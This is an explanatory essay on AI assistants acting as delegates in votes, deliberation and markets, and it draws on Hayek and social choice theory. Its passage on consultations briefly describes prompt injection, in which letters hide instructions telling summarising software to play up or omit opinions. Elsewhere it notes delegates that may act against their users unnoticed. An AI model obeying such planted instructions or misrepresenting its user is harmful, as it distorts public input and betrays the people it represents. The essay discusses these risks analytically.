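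Advisers can also help people talk to each other. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions, and when they did, the conversations improved and they reported more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) oppose giving language models any part in formal decisions but see promise in more informal uses like this one. They suggest that models could help citizens who struggle with the national language or cannot find what they need on government websites.

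An assistant acting as a spokesman would make it much easier to answer a consultation. A nurse who works nights and never attends public hearings could tell her assistant her views on the way home. But if everyone's assistant writes to the council, the bottleneck will move to the officials, who will need software to read the letters. Lazar and Manuali report that when researchers used language models to summarise public comments to a US agency, the models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning. They also cite evidence that models pick out what many people wrote and miss the unusual points. A summary might record that residents are worried about parking and omit the one household that the plan would seriously harm.

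Letters could also contain disguised instructions telling the software to play up one opinion or leave out another. Engineers call this attack prompt injection, and the cheating businesses used it in the simulated market. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates such attacks with opinions from a 2023 UK deliberation and examines how the attacks' success depends on the rhetoric used and on how opinion is divided.

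### Predicting how someone would vote

Delegates are the most ambitious of these assistants, and people proposed them well before anyone could build them. Gudiño-Rosero credits César Hidalgo with introducing "augmented democracy" in 2018. In Hidalgo's scheme, software agents help citizens take part in many more decisions than they would otherwise have time for. Citizens could then express views on individual proposals, as in direct democracy, with no more effort than it takes to choose a representative.

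In augmented democracy, each citizen controls an agent of their own. This differs from electing a machine that is said to listen to everybody, such as the "AI Mayor" that stood for office in Tama City, near Tokyo. It won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 when it stood again in 2022.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) was an early test of whether language models could fill this role. Its data came from a website that showed volunteers pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked which they preferred. The proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. They averaged about 33 choices each, out of 2,211 possible pairs, so even volunteers left nearly all the comparisons unanswered.

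The researchers further trained six models on the choices of half the participants and tested how well they predicted the other half's. The best, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where party loyalty gives no guidance. This is direct evidence that people have predictable preferences that a party vote does not convey.

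The test was less personal than the idea it was meant to support, because no citizen had trained an agent and the models knew the people in the second half only by traits such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for other participants. Some predictions also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. These models are now years out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current assistant could do.

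Uneven accuracy can do more damage than low accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people would vote 520 to 480 for a new tram line. If their delegates get 75 per cent of votes right on both sides, the line wins by 510 to 490. If they get 70 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents right, it loses by 460 to 540, although overall accuracy has barely changed. A better test might therefore be whether the group reaches the decision its members would have reached themselves, a standard that the AI researcher Daniel Jarrett and his colleagues proposed. The 75 per cent delegates would pass, even though they would cast 250 people's votes the wrong way.

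Gudiño and colleagues also used the models to estimate the preferences of all 267 participants from a small sample. The choices of a random 5 per cent, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how often the whole group preferred each proposal. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised the figure to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. This use is closer to opinion polling than to delegation. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the result applies only to them.

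In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose trying AI delegates in company votes first. Many people own shares through a mutual fund, whose managers vote on their behalf while knowing little about what they want. The fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2 per cent of those eligible signed up. Each policy bundles positions on different issues, like a party programme. An investor who supports climate measures in general but wants an exception for the industry she works in will find no policy on the list that fits her.

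In the proposed scheme, an AI model learns each investor's views from questions and interviews and estimates the probability that they would support a given proposal. The fund then multiplies each probability by that investor's share of the fund and adds up the results:

support = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *v* is the investor's share of the fund and *p* is the estimated probability. Suppose three investors own 60, 25 and 15 per cent of a fund, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Support is then 60 per cent. Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding. The largest investor then counts as a no, and support falls to 40 per cent. The same proposal can therefore pass or fail on the same predictions, depending on a technical choice that few investors would notice.

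Fulay and colleagues present a research agenda and have not run a trial, so they have no accuracy results. They suggest comparing the model's predictions with the votes investors cast. Company votes are an attractive place to start because few small investors vote now, so even an imperfect delegate could give them more influence. But shareholders have votes in proportion to their investment, so success there would not show that citizens with equal votes would accept the same arrangement.

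### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

Other researchers have gone beyond predicting votes and let agents debate. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information on, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the site picks a winner with a voting rule that compares them in pairs.

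Nobody has to be present for any of this. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each earlier participant's ranking until that participant's agent next visits. Until then, the group's decision depends partly on placements that neither the users nor their agents chose.

At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means as alike as possible. Opinions that agents wrote unattended averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with the same phrase. This pattern suggests that an agent gives the model's usual answer when it has little information about its user's view, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and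 some users may really have agreed with each other. Longer notes about the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The researchers did not compare the opinions with what users would have written themselves, so they cannot report how accurate the agents were.

Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them a recent action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users with agents hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Correcting an agent's notes doesn't change the opinions it has already written, so the most active agents create the most work for their users. If an agent has made the same mistake in 40 discussions, its user must find and fix all 40.

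The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues used the opinions from ten discussions to compare the site's method with nine other ways of producing a group statement. Two AI judges rated the site's statements the most representative, but scored them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to implement. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these much less representative of the participants than the site's statements, while the other rated them nearly as representative.

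Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They first had agents write rules for groups of AI systems on behalf of simulated people. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed as soon as they could, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the rules. The researchers therefore switched the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for the others.

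The researchers then recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety, in random order and on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the last, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, their own agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1.

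Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire people completed after each process, but the ten-point scale gives a little over half, and ratings made during the discussions give about 40 per cent. Agents did better on fairness, where they closed 82 per cent of the gap and did not differ significantly from direct discussion.

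No participant talked with another human in any of these processes. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, they were evenly split. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, but the researchers did not check this independently, and one person felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 when they spoke themselves. Having an agent speak for them evidently did not stop people from changing their minds, at least when they followed the discussion as it happened, which most Habermolt users do not do.

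An agent's influence also depended on how it behaved. In 5,947 further discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group split it equally, the score would be 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money went elsewhere. The budget came closer to a user's wishes when the user told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. It also came closer when the agent spoke later in the discussion or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four rival models. So although each person had one agent, they did not have the equal influence that one ballot each would have given them.

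### Whether politicians are more faithful agents

Lazar and Manuali observe that politicians often represent their voters poorly, and concede that well-functioning AI delegates could follow people's preferences more faithfully. A member of parliament has to disappoint some of the tens of thousands of people in the constituency because they disagree with each other, while a personal delegate has only one person to satisfy. A delegate may still act against its user's wishes, and a user who isn't watching may never find out. This is an obvious objection to letting software vote, but human representatives have the same fault, which economists call the principal-agent problem.

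The reply is partly right, but politicians mostly vote in public, where journalists and rivals have good reason to look for broken promises, whereas only the user can tell whether a personal delegate has voted wrongly. Users can correct a delegate at any time, without waiting for an election, but the record at Habermolt suggests that few will. Fulay and colleagues would have the delegate report each vote to its user and explain it, which helps only if the user reads the reports.

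A user could save time by checking only a sample of the votes. If a delegate gets a quarter of its votes wrong, a user who reviews ten of them at random has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. This check works only if the delegate is supposed to vote as its user would vote today. Fulay and colleagues hope that later delegates will predict how people would vote if they had time to study each question. A user who disagreed with such a vote could not easily tell whether the delegate had made a mistake or had correctly predicted what they would think after studying the question.

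Lazar and Manuali's own objections to AI delegates are based on other reasons. They considered the models of the time too unreliable at predicting people's judgements. They argue that citizens develop civic virtue by taking part in politics, and that voting by proxy removes the deliberation in which people change their minds. They also think language models are too opaque to make a decision legitimate, because nobody can inspect how a model produced its answer, whereas anyone can understand a majority vote.

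This last argument is strongest when a model writes the group's decision. If delegates cast ordinary votes and officials count them, the counting is as open as it is now. The losers could still doubt that the delegates on the winning side had voted as their users wanted. That doubt would be reasonable after a 51 to 49 result, but much less so after 80 to 20. A government could require each user to approve their delegate's vote before it counts. This would give the losers a better reason to accept a close result, but it would also take up time that delegates are meant to save.

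## Can an assistant know enough about what its user wants?

An assistant that votes on its user's behalf doesn't need to know the user well if the user approves every vote. Most of what advocates hope for requires more knowledge, because an assistant that bargains without consulting its user has to judge what the user would accept. Economists argued about a similar problem in the 1930s, when Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently.

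### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have the information. If one mind knew every resource, technique and preference, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. But people hold this knowledge in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Knowledge of what people want is scattered too, and an economy has to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

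Hayek grants that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, and almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else in knowledge of this kind. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine or surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. A planner can't get such facts from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Circumstances also change daily. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" must make the decision.

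That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and prices supply the missing information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin even if they don't know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hayek doubted that these adjustments were ever perfect, but he was impressed that tens of thousands of people moved in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

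### Dispersed, tacit and not yet formed

Later writers often confuse three different claims under the name "the knowledge problem". The first is that knowledge is dispersed among many people. The second is that some of it is tacit, so people can use it but cannot fully state it. The third is that some of it arises only when people choose and compete.

The 1945 essay is mainly about knowledge that is dispersed among many people. The shipper could easily say which steamer has room if someone asked in time. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses something wrong when a local business owner asks to extend a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up such cases by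 saying that we know more than we can tell.

Hayek developed the claim about new knowledge in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argues that competition is worth the considerable resources it takes only because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know or use, just as there would be no point in running a race if we knew who would win.

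The economist Lynne Kiesling applies this to ordinary shoppers. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, she asks what a can of grapefruit sparkling water is worth to you. Most people could not answer out of the blue. They find out when they face a choice, such as at an airport where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. On her account, shoppers form the valuation by choosing, so nobody could have collected it from them beforehand.

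The same thing happens on a larger scale with new products. Cosmos Institute recounts that Sony's surveys before 1979 found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no earlier survey could have revealed the demand.

### What assistants change

Personal assistants look like a good answer to the problem of dispersed knowledge. A planner has to gather everyone's knowledge in one place, whereas an assistant can leave it with the user and act on it there. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes such a future in a research programme's thesis, which contrasts a single all-knowing AI with a world of many agents, each of which holds its user's private information and pursues its own objectives. The man on the spot would gain a helper with access to the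 same local knowledge and no shortage of time.

The assistants would still need prices or something like them, since each would have information only about its own user's circumstances. Kiesling describes simulations by Imas and Krishnan in which universal use of AI agents cut welfare by 88 per cent, because the agents congested the market. The agents did not develop prices by themselves, but when the researchers introduced a price mechanism, the market recovered most of the gains.

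Tacit knowledge is harder for an assistant to get, but not always impossible. Polanyi thought that learning the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. Cars can now drive themselves, and their makers didn't need drivers to explain that skill, because a system can learn it from recordings of people driving. An assistant might similarly learn from its user's past choices that they turn down every flat with a dark kitchen, even if they have never mentioned kitchens.

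Cosmos Institute objects that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the bank manager interprets another person's intentions. It also points out that someone has to choose what to record. A loan file may contain a transcript and financial figures but omit the handshake. The history of driving is a reason to doubt the prediction that more computing power can never close this gap. The point about records is firmer. An assistant that reads its user's email and calendar will learn a lot about appointments but very little about which ones the user dreads.

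An assistant can't record a preference that hasn't formed yet, but it can guess. It may guess correctly that its user will want sparkling water on a hot day, because the user has been thirsty before. It has much less evidence when the user faces something new, such as a first child or a proposal to close the street. It could also prevent some preferences from forming. If an assistant in 1979 had shown its user only products that matched earlier purchases, the user might never have come across a Walkman.

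Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* takes this worry further, arguing that once algorithms with preset goals act on both sides of a deal, the market no longer discovers anything. That goes too far, because even if every agent's instructions are fixed, nobody knows in advance what price will balance all their bids, and the market still has to find it. But fixed instructions do rule out a shopper picking up something unexpected and realising that she wants it.

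The AI market experiments described earlier avoid this difficulty because the researchers fixed what each side wanted before trading began. Hayek said in 1968 that an artificial test of competition would be of little interest if the observer knew all the facts beforehand. This is too harsh on experiments that exposed real faults, such as agents accepting the first offer. But they tested whether agents could satisfy wants that someone had already put into words, and real users must first work out how to describe what they want.

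### The problem moves inside the household

McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin argued in a 2026 paper that AI agents relocate the knowledge problem rather than solve it. Kiesling summarises the argument in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (2026). When agents make it easy to search, bargain and pay, the main obstacle to a good deal becomes the user's difficulty in explaining what they want and checking that the agent understood.

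On this account, a user who delegates puts only some of what they know into instructions and limits, and the model infers some more. The rest stays with the user until they see the result and object that it isn't what they meant. People learn their own preferences partly from such surprises, so Kiesling describes delegation as a loop in which the user gives instructions, sees what happens, revises the instructions and delegates again.

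The loop needs someone to look at the results, but the agent is valuable largely because nobody has to watch it. Users cannot correct the agent without checking some of its work, and they save no time if they check all of it. McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin therefore treat trust as something that engineers should specify and test, as they do safety. In their view, an agent earns trust by keeping records that users can audit, letting users override it, and behaving safely when something fails.

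Their main example is household electricity. A home may have an electric car, solar panels and a heat pump, and the price of power may change every few minutes. No family wants to follow that price all night. In TESS, a system that Kiesling and Chassin helped build, the owner's priorities go into each device as a schedule of bids. The devices then bid in a local market and adjust themselves to the resulting price.

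Suppose a local power line can carry 12 kilowatts, and four devices each need 4. A heat pump bids 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a water heater 22, one car 18 and another 10. The first three get power, and the second car waits. If the lowest successful bid sets the price, they pay 18 cents. If a fault cuts the line's capacity to 8 kilowatts, the price rises to 22 cents and the first car waits too. The market keeps the load within the limit, and no household has to explain why it wants power.

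But suppose the owner of the second car has to leave for the airport at five in the morning. She told the car weeks ago to charge as cheaply as possible, and her flight is written on a piece of paper on the fridge, so the car has no record of it. If she had been awake, she would have bid 60 cents. The auction gave the right result for the bids it received, but her car's bid was too low. The knowledge problem has moved from the market to her car, which needs information about the flight to bid correctly.

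Such markets have worked outside the laboratory. In the Olympic Peninsula trial in Washington State, more than a hundred households took part in a real-time electricity auction for a year. Those who paid the changing price saved 27 per cent on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent. The system also stayed within the limit on the local line, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts.

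The trial took place in 2006 and 2007, so its devices followed programmed rules and did not learn about their users as a language model might. It shows that people can usefully delegate bidding to a device that has only very crude information about what they want. Electricity is a favourable case, though. A household mainly trades comfort and convenience against cost. If the house is cold on Tuesday, the owner notices and changes the setting on Wednesday, so mistakes do little harm and the loop Kiesling describes runs quickly. A vote on closing a street comes once, and a resident may not learn for years whether the delegate judged well, which leaves very few chances to learn by trial and error as a thermostat's owner can.

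### Why AI might favour the centre instead

The technology behind personal assistants could also strengthen the central planner that Hayek opposed. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models this as a question about who should own a firm's assets. In a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, for example, each manager can put effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify this effort, so managers make it only if they expect to share in the gains.

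A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if talks with headquarters break down, so she has more reason to learn about her customers. Headquarters, for its part, can coordinate the two cafés. In the simplest version of the model, central ownership is certain to produce more value if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of that effort's value she could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Below that level, either arrangement might be better.

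Hayek's argument adds a restriction to this model. Suppose the manager cannot pass on what she knows about her customers, and the café is worthless without that knowledge. Owning the building then doesn't let headquarters do anything more, and taking ownership from her only weakens her incentive to learn, so local ownership is better. But if AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, the restriction no longer holds and the original condition applies again.

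Headquarters must also be able to process what it collects. For *N* cafés, of which it can handle only *K* at once, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can handle 50 of them, λ must exceed about 2.4 before central ownership is sure to do better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, that threshold falls to 1.2.

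Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support in American retailing. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office decides what each store will stock. The four largest retailers' share of the US market grew from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and retailers may have grown for other reasons, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

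They also describe forces that work against centralisation. Models that predict consumers' preferences work less well when those preferences are highly idiosyncratic. Privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and people may want a human to make some decisions. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to copy, a local manager can use it without giving up her café, which is close to what advocates of personal assistants have in mind. In the model, however, the centre still has the advantage when the gains from coordination are large and people can achieve little alone, as is the case with many of the collective problems that assistants are supposed to solve.

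### One host, millions of assistants

Each user may have a separate assistant, but one company may run millions of them on its own servers. The users' knowledge is then dispersed only in the sense that the company keeps it in separate files. Hayek took the dispersal of knowledge to be a fact about human minds, but for hosted assistants it would depend on company policy, the law, and technical measures such as encryption.

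In the earlier example of 100 residents and a noisy firm, each resident might tell an assistant, in private and without exaggerating, how badly the machine disturbs their sleep. If the host added up these reports, it could see that the total harm exceeds the firm's $900 gain. The host would then know the private information that obstructs bargaining in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, and could propose a fair payment.

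It could equally tell the firm how much the residents would pay for quiet. People who suspected this would have a reason to mislead their own assistants, which would make the information less reliable. Brunnermeier (2026), in a paper for a central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole, warns of a related imbalance, in which an agent can work out how people reason and react but people may not be able to do the same with the agent.

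Even an honest host would know only what users had told their assistants and what their behaviour had revealed, so it would fall short of Hayek's all-knowing mind. It would not know what users could not express or had not yet decided. Pooling the files of a million users would not supply that information directly, although it would let the host guess what one user wants from what similar users chose.

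### How well models predict individuals

Researchers have tested such guesses by building "digital twins", AI models that answer questions as a particular person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then answered a long-running US survey of social attitudes in each person's place. The participants also took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart.

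The twins matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. This figure is easy to misread as the share of answers the twins got right. Twins that knew only a few demographic facts about each person scored 71 per cent on this relative scale. Two hours of conversation therefore improved accuracy, but most of it was available without the conversation.

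A twin can also score highly with little information about its person. If eight in ten people answer yes to every question, a program that always answers yes will be right 80 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual. It will be wrong about people with unusual views, who have the most to gain from an assistant of their own.

A stricter test is whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do so too. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 such studies, with twins built from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their twins averaged about 0.2, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation among people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Detailed personal data improved how well the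 twins' answers tracked differences between people, but barely improved their predictions of each person's exact answer.

Neither study tested an assistant that someone had used for a year, and both relied on models that are now old. Current assistants have more to learn from and may do considerably better. Even with better models, the comparison with people's own repeated answers will remain a problem. If people change their answers to one question in five after two weeks, some of those questions may have no settled answer for an assistant to learn. The assistant could predict either the first answer or the second, but more accurate prediction would not settle which one it should act on.

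### Better than what it replaces

Advocates can reply that an assistant with imperfect knowledge of its user only has to do better than the ballot, form or hurried choice it replaces, and those are often poor. A form may offer three boxes, none of which fits. A family without a bidding thermostat leaves the heating on rather than weighing the price of power every five minutes. Hayek defended markets in the same way in his 1968 lecture, arguing that it was unfair to compare them with an ideal that no known method could reach, and that they should be compared with the other methods available.

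This is a good reply for the electricity market, and for any decision the user would otherwise neglect. It is weaker when someone could ask the user. In Park and colleagues' study, a person's own answer from two weeks earlier was a better guide than the twin (81 per cent accurate, against 69). The twin is useful for questions nobody has asked that person, but a council that wants residents' opinions on one street can ask them.

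The reply also fails when people find out what they want by making the choice. A resident might go to a meeting opposed to closing the street, hear from a neighbour whose child was nearly run over, and leave in favour. If an assistant had submitted her opinion that morning in place of her attending, it would have represented her view accurately, and better than the council's form, but she would not have heard the neighbour and changed her mind. Comparing the assistant only with the form sets too low a standard, because the assistant would replace the meeting too.

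Votes raise a further difficulty, because a ballot records a decision as well as an opinion. A voter who ticks a box in a hurry may choose badly, but she has still made a decision that others can hold her to. If an assistant predicts her vote instead, she has not made a decision, and the prediction is only evidence of what she would have chosen. Even if the prediction were a better guide to her interests than her ballot, it might give the losing side less reason to accept the result.

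Users may also come to trust an assistant on easy decisions and then give it hard ones. Someone whose assistant reliably picks the cheapest phone contract may let it choose a pension, although its success with contracts is little evidence that it knows how they feel about risk. The user's most important decisions can then get worse even if their decisions improve on average.

In many of these cases, the assistant can ask the user instead of leaving her to make a hurried choice or silently deciding for her. Suppose the car could save its owner 40 cents by charging later, but there is a 2 per cent chance that she needs it early, and an uncharged car would cost her $50. The expected loss from waiting is $1, which is more than the saving, so the car should not wait without checking. If she values the attention needed to answer a question at 20 cents, asking is worth about 19 cents more on average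 than charging straight away. This calculation is reliable only if the assistant has a fair idea of how likely it is to be wrong. If it puts the chance of an early start at one in a thousand, it will expect to lose only 5 cents by waiting, and will delay charging without asking her.

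## Do loyal assistants add up to good collective choices when values conflict?

Even if every assistant knew exactly what its user wanted and acted on it faithfully, a group of users would still need a way to turn its members' wishes into one decision. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics and political science, studies rules for doing this. Its central results are proofs that no rule can meet every requirement people might reasonably set.

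### A majority that goes in circles

Three neighbours have to decide whether to close their street to cars, charge drivers a fee, or leave it open. Asha has small children and wants as little traffic as possible. Ben runs a shop and would like fewer cars outside it, but a closure would stop his deliveries. Carol would rather leave the street open, but she prefers a closure to a fee because a fee would let rich drivers through and keep poor ones out.

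| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Close | Charge | Leave open |
| Ben | Charge | Leave open | Close |
| Carol | Leave open | Close | Charge |

Asha and Carol would rather close the street than charge. Asha and Ben would rather charge than leave it open. Ben and Carol would rather leave it open than close it. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

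None of the neighbours has made a mistake, and perfect assistants would report exactly these rankings. If the neighbours vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order. If they start with closing the street against charging, closing wins but then loses to leaving it open. If they start with charging against leaving it open, charging wins but then loses to closing. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome by putting their preferred option last. If delegates could vote again every minute, they would find a majority for replacing the current option every time.

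A ballot with only two options can't produce a cycle, which is one advantage of the narrow ballots that Schneier complained about. If every ranking is equally likely, a large electorate has no option that beats all the others about 9 per cent of the time with three options, 25 per cent with five and 49 per cent with ten. Real opinions are less random, so cycles are rarer in practice. But assistants that can draft new proposals, as the agents on Habermolt do, would give voters more options.

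### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule than majority voting could avoid this trouble. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group, without cycles. The usual modern version of his theorem sets four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
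- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it produces no answer from the three neighbours' rankings. A points system always produces an answer but fails the third. Suppose five residents each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank closing the street first, leaving it open second and charging last. The other two rank leaving it open first, closing it second and charging last. Closing wins by 8 points to 7. If those two residents move charging up to second place, closing falls to 6 points and loses to leaving the street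 open, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two options is better.

A loyal assistant would notice this and advise the two residents to pretend they like the fee. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule that always picks one winner from three or more possible outcomes, without using chance, either gives one person total control or sometimes rewards a false ranking like theirs. Most voters cannot exploit this because they don't know enough about how others will vote. Assistants that survey the other voters could make such tactics routine, and the rankings they submitted would then be weaker evidence of what people want.

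Companies that train a single language model for everyone already use a form of the points system, which is called the Borda count in voting theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the standard way of pooling different raters' choices is equivalent to the Borda count.

### Better information, cheaper bargaining and compromise

The voting rules covered by Arrow's theorem use only rankings, so they don't account for how much each person cares. Assistants could supply that information, for example by rating the options for their users from 0 to 10.

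| | Close | Charge | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Carol | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 15 |

Charging wins, and there is no longer a cycle. But adding the ratings this way treats a 10 from Asha as equal to a 10 from Ben. If Asha has twice as much at stake because her children play in the street, her ratings should count double, and closing then wins by 24 points to 22.

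The economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions a group's valuation of an outcome must be a weighted sum of its members' valuations:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each member and the group choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain, and that the group follows any preference all its members share. It does not determine how much weight each member's preferences should get. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Even equal weights require a common scale for comparing people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy, such as judging that one person's severe illness matters more than another's discomfort in a mask, but they argue that such comparisons always need an ethical justification,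 which more data about each person's preferences cannot provide.

Easier bargaining helps less than one might expect, and under majority rule it can make decisions less stable. Suppose the three neighbours must divide a £300 grant by majority vote. If they plan to take £100 each, Ben and Carol can agree to take £150 each and leave Asha nothing. Asha can then offer Ben £200 and keep £100. Whatever the division, two of the three could get more by agreeing on a different one. People usually stop haggling because they get tired or embarrassed, but assistants could keep going. The neighbours could end the cycle by requiring unanimous consent, but everyone would then have a veto, and with it the same reasons to exaggerate that make large private bargains fail.

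Compromise is more promising. If the neighbours cared only about the amount of traffic, the options would lie on a scale from open, through a fee, to closed. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone has a favourite point on such a scale and likes options less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. Carol breaks this pattern by ranking the fee last, because she thinks it is unfair to poor drivers. If every household got some free trips, she might prefer the fee to a closure, and it would then beat both other options by two votes to one. An assistant that knew her reasons, and not just her ranking, could find this proposal quickly.

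Lazar and Manuali doubt that a shortage of proposals is what holds democracies back. They argue that people in an open debate put forward enough options, and that whether a compromise succeeds depends mostly on the interests at stake. This is plausible for a national tax, which thousands of experts have examined. A dispute over one street gets much less attention, so a well-informed assistant can contribute more there.

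### Majorities that contradict themselves

A council usually has to give reasons for closing a street, and a group's reasons can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose the neighbours agree to close the street only if its traffic is dangerous and closing it would not just move the danger to the next street.

| | The traffic is dangerous | The danger would not move | Close the street |
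|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for closing the street, but a majority also opposes closing it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named it the discursive dilemma. It resembles Ostrogorski's paradox, except that here the group's decision contradicts the reasons its majority accepts.

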